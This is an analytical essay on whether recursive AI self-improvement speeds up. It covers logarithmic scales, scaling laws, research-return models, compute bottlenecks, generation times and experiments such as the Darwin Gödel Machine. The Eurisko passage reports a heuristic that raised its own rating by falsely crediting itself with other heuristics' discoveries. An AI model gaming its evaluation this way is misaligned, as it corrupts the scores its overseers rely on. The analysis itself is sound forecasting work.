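But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, as several readers told rwallace. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point each. At 800 points the ratio should be a hundred to one. A gain of 73 points multiplies the ratio by about 1.5, whatever the starting level. From the same games, someone who measures chess skill in Elo points therefore finds a fixed gain per doubling, while someone who measures it by the ratio of scores finds a fixed percentage gain.

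Factoring large numbers gives a similar result. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. That progress is linear in digits but exponential in the size of the number, since 5.5 more digits make a number roughly 300,000 times as large. Grace's general point is that "progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure." Which measure matters depends on the application. Raising a translation program's accuracy from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, so it arguably helps users much more than a rise from 30% to 31%.

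### Is it the computing power?

The straight line in chess also combines two kinds of progress, since people wrote better programs while computers were getting faster. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, while Grace's noisier estimates suggest that hardware accounted for only about half of the progress. Thompson and colleagues compared ratings with computing power alone, and newer programs usually ran on faster machines, so the 88% probably includes some of the effect of better programming.

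Testing one program with more computing power and no other changes avoids this problem. In one test of the chess program Houdini 3, doubling the search from about 2,000 positions per move to 4,000 gained roughly 300 points. Doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million gained only 79. Near perfect play, most games between strong programs are draws, so there is less room to gain points.

The line in chess stayed fairly straight for sixty years partly because programmers kept writing better programs. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern chess algorithms are worth a hundredfold increase in computing power, or nearly seven doublings. Running on a 1994 home computer, the program Stockfish can play as well as IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

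The program mattered even more in Go. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on rules that people had written by hand, and a faster processor didn't improve their play. In 2006 programmers introduced a method that plays out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that do best. Go programs then began to improve with extra computing power, as chess programs did. How much a doubling of computing power helps therefore depends on whether anyone has found an algorithm that can use it.

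### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues also studied three fields that matter more to the economy. When computing power was ten times greater, the error in three-day temperature forecasts was a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower, predictions of protein shapes scored 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, and BP's success rate at drilling exploratory offshore wells was 43 percentage points higher. They concluded that linear improvement in results requires exponential growth in computing power.

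The evidence is strongest for weather, where the records cover several decades. The protein result comes from five models. The oil result comes from one company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others that had too little data or data they didn't trust. BP's figure also leaves out a strong trend in the other direction, which arises because companies drill the easy wells first.

None of these lines can stay straight. The average error of a three-day forecast was 3.0 degrees in 2017. If that line stayed straight, nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the error to zero, which is impossible because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere perfectly. The computing needed for a visible step also varies with the problem. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three spatial dimensions takes about eight times the computation, which is three doublings for one step.

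### Chips and the people who design them

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort rose in other industries while research productivity fell.

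The number of researchers rose, but by far less than the doubling per generation that rwallace describes. If density doubled about 25 times over the period, an 18-fold increase means that each doubling, or generation, took roughly 12% more researchers than the one before. The computing power that engineers use to design chips has grown much faster, and rwallace may be right that it doubles with each generation of chips.

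Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to how Bloom and colleagues measured progress. After 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. The earlier version estimated that the number of researchers had grown 25-fold. Each researcher therefore produces more than a million times as much as in 1970 if output means density added, but a twenty-fifth as much if it means the percentage by which density grows.

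Bloom and colleagues have a good reason for using percentages, because economists measure economic growth that way. Their result shows that a constant percentage rate of improvement took a growing number of people, but it can't show that ideas get harder to find in every sense.

### When a better method replaces more resources

Some improvements need no extra computing power. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 20 million. Switching to merge sort therefore gives the same speedup as 25,000 times the computing power, or between fourteen and fifteen doublings, and the speedup grows with the length of the list. Someone had to invent merge sort, but after that anyone could use it for free.

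In the 2010 thread, a reader offered a more dramatic example. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher challenged the public to factor RSA-129, a number with 129 digits. The reader gave the classic estimate as around 10¹⁵ years, even for a computer that could do one step of the arithmetic every nanosecond. Volunteers using about 1,600 computers factored it in 1994, after about eight months, with a newer method called the quadratic sieve. Faster hardware can't explain this, because 1,600 computers that fast would still have taken more than 600 billion years to do the work in the original estimate.

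The estimate was probably far too high, though. In 1978 the same inventors published a formula for the running time of the fastest method they knew, which implies about 20,000 years for a 129-digit number at a million steps per second. The 1994 team used roughly 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions per second. The comparison is rough because a step and an instruction aren't the same amount of work, but the better method can't explain most of the apparent leap.

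Grace found a wide range of rates. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which businesses use for scheduling and planning, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Programs for a standard kind of logic puzzle improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions. Grace warns that people tend to notice the fields where progress has been fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that across several areas of computer science, better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years, while some areas stagnated.

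rwallace replied that a better algorithm usually speeds up only a small part of a larger job. That is often true, but as the reader pointed out, sometimes the algorithm is the whole job. A stronger reply is that big algorithmic gains may not repeat. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing names can sort a million of them in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, so merge sort left almost nothing for a cleverer one to gain. Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI, or how close today's methods are to it.

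### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can measure the returns to computing power much more precisely. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls by a steady percentage each time the computing power for training doubles, so long as developers also increase the size of the model and the amount of text. The relationship held over a more than millionfold range of computing power. Such relationships are called scaling laws, although they are patterns in data that nobody has derived from a generally accepted theory.

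Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published a more detailed version in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406/N⁰·³⁴ + 411/D⁰·²⁸

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model could predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

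Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between more weights and more text, the loss falls to 1.86, and with a hundred times, it falls to 1.81. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the last, but each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining loss above 1.69, at least over this range. Researchers who later reanalysed the data got a formula of the same shape with somewhat different constants.

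In this narrow sense rwallace's rule has held up well. But people use AI to complete tasks, not to achieve a low loss. If a task has ten steps and the AI must get all of them right, a 20% chance of error on each step means it completes the task 11% of the time. Halving the error rate to 10% raises this to 35%, and halving it again to 5% raises it to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only completed tasks. Scaling laws predict the loss, but they can't be used to calculate how much loss separates a system like a chimpanzee from one like a person.

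### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Model names are a poor guide to the size of a generation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. That is a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, from one numbered model to the next.

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch concluded that GPT-5 probably broke this pattern by taking less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI got larger gains for its money by expanding this second stage on a smaller model than by expanding the first stage. Epoch expected GPT-6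 to use more compute again, and saw GPT-5 as an exception to a longer trend.

GPT-5 was better than the model before it but had a smaller final training run, so a better model doesn't always need twice the training compute of the last. GPT-5 may still have been expensive to develop. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. OpenAI's total research computing could therefore have doubled between the two models.

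Comparing AI capability over several years requires a common scale. The two best-known are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and its tasks are mostly in software.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
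|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points, or 19%, while the time horizon grew 61-fold. The index uses an S-shaped curve much like the one behind Elo, in which adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success on a test by a fixed factor, so its points are also logarithmic. Its zero is arbitrary too, so a 19% rise has no particular meaning.

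The time horizon can exaggerate in the other direction. If an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-minute task. Halving the risk to 0.5% doubles its horizon to about 138 minutes, although the AI has only become somewhat more careful. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth. The table's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate that correction.

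Both measures show that progress has sped up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

rwallace said that sustained faster-than-exponential improvement would refute the rule, and a falling doubling time could be the start of it. But on Epoch's index the rate changed once and then held, at about 14 points a year in data to September 2026. Later estimates of the doubling time for METR's horizon are around four months, longer than 89 days. Companies were also spending much more on AI during these years. So far the record fits a single change of pace better than progress that keeps speeding up.

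### How much do better methods contribute?

To test the doubling rule on AI models, we need to know how much of each gain came from better methods. OpenAI defines algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. Researchers multiply compute by this efficiency to get effective compute. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, a developer with the same computers has twice the effective compute.

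Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match an image-recognition program from 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models from 2012 to 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, or a gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year.

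The answer depends considerably on how fast efficiency improves. If training compute grows fivefold and the best score on the Epoch index rises by 14 points each year, efficiency gains of 1.7 times a year make each doubling of effective compute worth about 4.5 points. With gains of four times a year, each doubling is worth only 3.2 points.

The gains from better methods may depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations of the past decade on small models. These tests accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows as the model gets larger. A single yearly rate for models of every size is therefore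 misleading, and some of the progress people credit to better methods would have been much smaller without more computing power.

Using effective compute to test the rule is also somewhat circular. Researchers usually infer an efficiency gain when a new model does better than its computing power would predict. They then express the gain as the extra compute that an older method would have needed. Capability plotted against effective compute calculated this way will tend to fall on the expected line whether or not the rule is true. A proper test would have to measure efficiency in one set of experiments and capability in another.

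### Law, regularity or choice of scale

The doubling rule has exceptions. A fixed chess program gains less from each successive doubling, GPT-5 improved on a model trained with more compute, and chip makers needed only about 12% more researchers for each new generation. In sorting, a single idea can be worth more than fourteen doublings and then leave almost no room for further improvement.

The doubling claim holds up much better as a rough regularity. In many fields, people have had to multiply their resources, rather than add a fixed amount each time, to keep getting gains that look equal on the usual scales. If training a model costs $100 million and each new generation takes twice the resources of the last at constant prices, the tenth generation after it costs about $100 billion. Cheaper computing and better algorithms reduce this cost, but both require research of their own.

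Whether every doubling brings the same gain depends largely on the scale. A constant percentage becomes a constant number of points in Elo ratings and the Epoch index, and a modest fall in errors can become a doubling of METR's horizon. A generation isn't a fixed unit either, since developers decide when a change deserves a new name. XiXiDu's claim that each generation takes one doubling could therefore be true or false of the same models, depending on how someone counts the generations.

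Even where each generation of AI does take twice the resources of the last, that is a weak obstacle as long as people are willing to pay for it. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about every five months. We can't infer from the rule how many doublings separate human-level ability from something as far above it as we are above chimpanzees, or that the number is out of reach.

Grace suggests avoiding most of the trouble with scales by measuring output in the same units as input. That is probably the useful measure for predicting whether self-improvement will speed up. If the input is research effort, this means measuring how much additional research a better AI can do, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement.

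## Can self-improvement outrun its rising costs?

A better AI can do more research, but improvements may get harder to find as software gets better. Self-improvement speeds up if the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

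### The standard model

The model tracks software efficiency, S, which is the amount of work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. The growth rate of S depends on the research input, R:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

R could be the number of researchers, and the constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

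Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling S divides it by 2^β. Growth stays steady when these effects cancel, which happens when S doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. If r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is steady exponential growth. If r is below 1, the extra research doesn't fully make up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

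XiXiDu's claim about resources is the middle case, because r is exactly 1 if each doubling of S takes a doubling of research input. By itself, the claim rules out an intelligence explosion but not steady growth. An AI that doubled its efficiency every year would be about a thousand times as efficient after ten years, on the same chips. A modest error in the claim would change the outcome. If doubling the research made software 2.3 times as efficient, r would be 1.2, and if it made software only 1.7 times as efficient, r would be 0.8.

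The table shows how long five doublings take, in months, if β is 1 and the first takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Third | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Fourth | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Fifth | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 81 | 60 | 46 |

The differences grow with time. Ten doublings take about 20 years at r = 0.8, ten years at r = 1 and less than six years at r = 1.2. (With β at 1, an r of 1.2 means that λ is also 1.2, although economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2 and the five doublings take 48 months.)

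Progress can be fast even if r is low. If r is 0.8 and AI suddenly multiplies the research input by ten, the first doubling takes about two months instead of twelve. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, but all five doublings together take about 13 months.

Growth is much slower if research ability rises only with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of S adds a fixed amount of research ability. Suppose λ and β are both 1, the AI starts with one unit of research ability, and each doubling adds one more. The five doublings then take 12, 14, 20, 32 and 52 months, for a total of 130. They would take 372 months if the AI's research ability never improved. Princeton CITP points out that, in the long run, this kind of growth is "barely more than linear".

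According to the Princeton post, designing machines very plausibly has diminishing returns like those in chess. But an AI that becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself. For its research ability to rise only logarithmically, extra copies would have to add almost nothing once there were many. That could happen if they all needed the same scarce equipment.

The model also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. A cleverer AI might find improvements that no number of weaker ones would find, so the model could understate what self-improvement can do. Economists use efficiency because they can measure it roughly, whereas nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

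### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. It estimates that software efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. Software efficiency and research input have then grown about equally fast, so r is about 1.

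Each of these figures is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from 1.5 times for small models to ten times for all methods combined. If research input triples each year, these estimates imply values of r from about 0.4 to about 2.1. The same model would predict that self-improvement dies out at the lowest value and keeps accelerating at the highest.

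The research input is just as hard to measure. Companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI for their own research, and that spending has been changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't, r is lower than the estimate. But companies also use ideas from universities, where computing power has probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the input's growth rate and so raise r.

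Other methods give equally uncertain results. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input and efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96. Using the number of published papers as the input gives central estimates of r above 1 for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the ranges are wide and extend below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is optimistic about the returns and concludes that feedback could overcome their decline.

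I don't think these estimates show whether the true value is above or below 1. Distinguishing 0.8 from 1.2 would take much better data, so it's hard to dismiss either possibility. The value could also change once AI does most of the research, since all the estimates come from a period when people did it.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments that test their ideas. If a laboratory doubles its researchers but not its chips, each researcher can run half as many experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models, or they might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

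Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which laboratories increase their computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like cars and tyres, if it is below 1.

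If σ is above 1, AI researchers can eventually make up for a fixed supply of chips, and an explosion needs only an r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the r needed depends on labour's share of the research input. If that share is a third, doubling the AI researchers raises the research input by only 26%, and r has to be above 3. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps the research input, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

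One estimate of σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, uses 27 yearly records of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and DeepMind from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 makes the two strong substitutes.

But the largest AI models also grew, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

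Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

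The more optimistic estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would mean that a shortage of chips eventually stops an explosion.

Better software may ease the shortage by reducing the computing that experiments need. If a new training method halves the computing needed for every model, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply that this doesn't increase the number of large experiments, because the company can use the same savings to train a more powerful model, and its experiments then have to grow with the model. That is true if the company always builds the most powerful model it can, but if it stopped doing so for a while, it could use the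 savings for research.

Their calculation also treats all researchers as equally good. An AI that predicted experimental results better than people do could save chips by skipping many experiments that would fail. Hiring more average researchers would not have this effect, so past hiring data can't show how large it would be.

### How much research does a better AI add?

The examples above assumed that AI does all the research. Since it now does only part, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI increases total research effort. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort for progress to keep its pace without more people or chips. That works out to roughly 15% more research effort per point. A larger increase per point would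 produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. As of early 2025, studies had found no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive. By April 2026, staff at Anthropic said using Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's best models had improved by about 16 index points over roughly this period, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of AI raises research effort by a little under half, which isn't enough to keep self-improvement going at the same pace.

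The fourfold figure comes from people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also applies only to human tasks, which are just part of research, so the true response could be well below 9% per point. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the recent response could be higher. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the response would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

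Even if AI crosses the threshold, the acceleration may not last. If AI can speed up only half the work of training a model, training can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such progress to come in spurts, stalling after each one until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot may quickly clear the low branches and still be unable to reach the high ones. A burst of improvements when a company first uses AI agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents can keep up that rate. Finding out how long the gains last requires experiments with actual systems.

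Some improvements may also be useless without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until training compute also increases. Past progress fits this pattern to some extent, since many improvements have helped large models more than small ones. But companies were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods that worked without them. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for such methods.

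The feedback could also be strong in AI research and weak elsewhere. A program can easily check whether new code runs faster, but nobody can quickly tell whether a long-term business plan is good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress might accelerate on tasks with clear scores, such as programming and mathematics, well before it accelerates on most other work.

### How short can a generation get?

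At r = 1.2, the doublings in the table get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 93 months. Few people expect real progress to become infinite, since something would stop it first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the standard equation makes such growth look easier than it is.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI or its developers have to design, train and test a new version before it can contribute to research. The paper calls the time this takes the generation time. If generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Each can bring only a finite gain, so growth can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gains are.

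Shorter generations remove this limit only if they shrink fast enough. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth generation taking 12/n months, the total grows without limit, though slowly. Ten generations take 35 months and a hundred take 62. The paper proves that growth becomes infinite by a fixed date if and only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

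An intelligence explosion doesn't need growth to become infinite. An AI could double its efficiency in one year, quadruple it in the next and multiply it by eight in the year after. The growth rate would keep rising even though every generation took a year. According to the paper, we should expect this faster-than-exponential but never infinite growth when improvements feed back strongly and generations can't become arbitrarily short.

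How short generation times can become depends on what the AI is improving. It can rewrite its agent code in seconds, but redesigning the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Rewriting agent code affects only a small part of the system, so its gains will probably run out soon if nothing else changes. According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

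In the scenario the paper presents as quite plausible, AI progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and the time between AI generations gets shorter. When that time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off.

That higher rate could still be extreme. If each generation took one month and doubled the software's efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that AI could be dangerous even if it made research ten times as fast with no further acceleration, since every year would bring a decade of progress.

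Generation time also limits what anyone can learn from a short record. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months would show that progress was speeding up, but not whether it would keep speeding up. An estimate of r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later, and a value below 1 could rise.

### Chips that help to design chips

Chip design was rwallace's example of a feedback loop that already existed. By that account, each generation of computers took about twice as much computing power to design as the last, and the previous generation of chips supplied that power, as in the model with r = 1.

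The human brains in that loop matter because a process with several steps can't go faster than its slowest step. That step was probably still the work of Intel's engineers, unless, as one reader put it, they did nothing except press a button every few months to get a new design.

The number of researchers needed to double chip density grew 18-fold, which supports this reply. The loop supplied only its own computing power, and the extra researchers came from outside it.

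The same history suggests that the loop could have been much stronger without human researchers in it. Their number grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled some 25 times, or about six times for each doubling of researchers. If researchers were the only input, r for chip density would be about 6. In that case, AI designers whose numbers doubled each time density doubled would speed up progress dramatically.

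Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar possibility in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. Each doubling makes the AI work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long, and the entire infinite series of doublings takes four years.

Solomonoff's example leaves out most of what makes chips hard to improve. Each doubling has taken more research and more expensive factories than the last. The estimate of 6 also leaves out the factories, so it is probably far too high for the industry as a whole. A faster designer still has to wait for someone to build the equipment, make test chips and find out why some fail. Removing the human designers therefore wouldn't remove every slow step, though rwallace's example doesn't show that a fully automated loop would grow at the old rate.

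Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots produce more chips. These loops can reinforce one another. Economic loops can help too, because a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates if the combined strength of the software and economic loops is above 1. Their 9% estimate gives the software loop a strength of just under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply a little over 0.4.

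Nobody has measured whether self-improvement can outrun its rising costs. Expanding hardware is slower than improving software because people have to build factories, data centres and power stations, and opponents can block construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

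## What have self-improving systems achieved so far?

By rwallace's rule, even a closed loop, where a process's output improves the process itself, should bring exponential progress at best. For anything faster, rwallace suggested looking at programming tools, chip design and a program called Eurisko. Researchers have since built more direct tests, in which a language model rewrites the agent code around it.

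A fixed procedure that tries changes and keeps the good ones will raise a system's score for as long as there are good changes left to find. A rising score alone therefore doesn't show that each improvement helps the system find the next. Showing that requires comparing a system that uses each improvement to look for the next one with a system that doesn't.

### Two early loops

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself. Suppose they add a trick that makes every compiled program run 20% faster. They compile the new version with the old compiler, then use the result to compile the new version again. The second copy is 20% faster than the first, because a compiler is a compiled program too. A third copy would be identical to the second. The developers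 of GCC, a widely used compiler, check for errors by having it compile itself twice and confirming that the results match. The speed gain happens only once, because running faster doesn't enable a compiler to come up with new tricks.

In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat began writing Eurisko, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. It could apply these heuristics to each other to produce new ones. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*, and won. He won again the next year under changed rules, but he gave himself about 60% of the credit. One heuristic earned a high rating by listing itself as a contributor to other heuristics' discoveries. Eurisko's discoveries eventually tapered off. Lenat decided that the program lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project to write down everyday knowledge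 by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a programming test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two simple tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

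1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent takes the test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks has a selection weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. A new agent that solves only 20% of its tasks has a weight of about 0.05, so the system still occasionally picks it as a parent. This turned out to be useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that did worse than their parents.

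The agents could change their tools, their instructions and the order in which they worked, but not the language model, the test, the way the system picked parents or the step that proposed new features.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. Each task is to fix a real problem reported in open-source software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of that probably went to testing, since testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350.

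The improvements would look familiar to programmers. One agent learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file. Another tried again if its solution was empty or changed only the test files. Later agents wrote several solutions and had a model choose the best, so some of the system's gain came from using more computing per task, which raises running costs.

The best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The new code also worked with some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The code from the Polyglot run transferred much less well, raising the scores of two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each.

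### How much did the feedback add?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so each agent modifies the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
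| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In the third version, the original agent did all the editing, so nothing the system learned could help it make the next change. It still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Ordinary search therefore accounts for almost two-thirds of the improvement, and feedback from earlier changes accounts for at most the remaining 11 points, or 22 of the 200 tasks.

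The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct measure of the ability to make changes. It was 51.3% (41 of 80) in the full system, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) when the starting agent made every change. The improved agents seem to have been better at modifying agents, which recursion requires.

However, the full run cost about $22,000, while the run without feedback cost about $10,000. With another $12,000, the simpler version might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had already tapered off.

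### The successors

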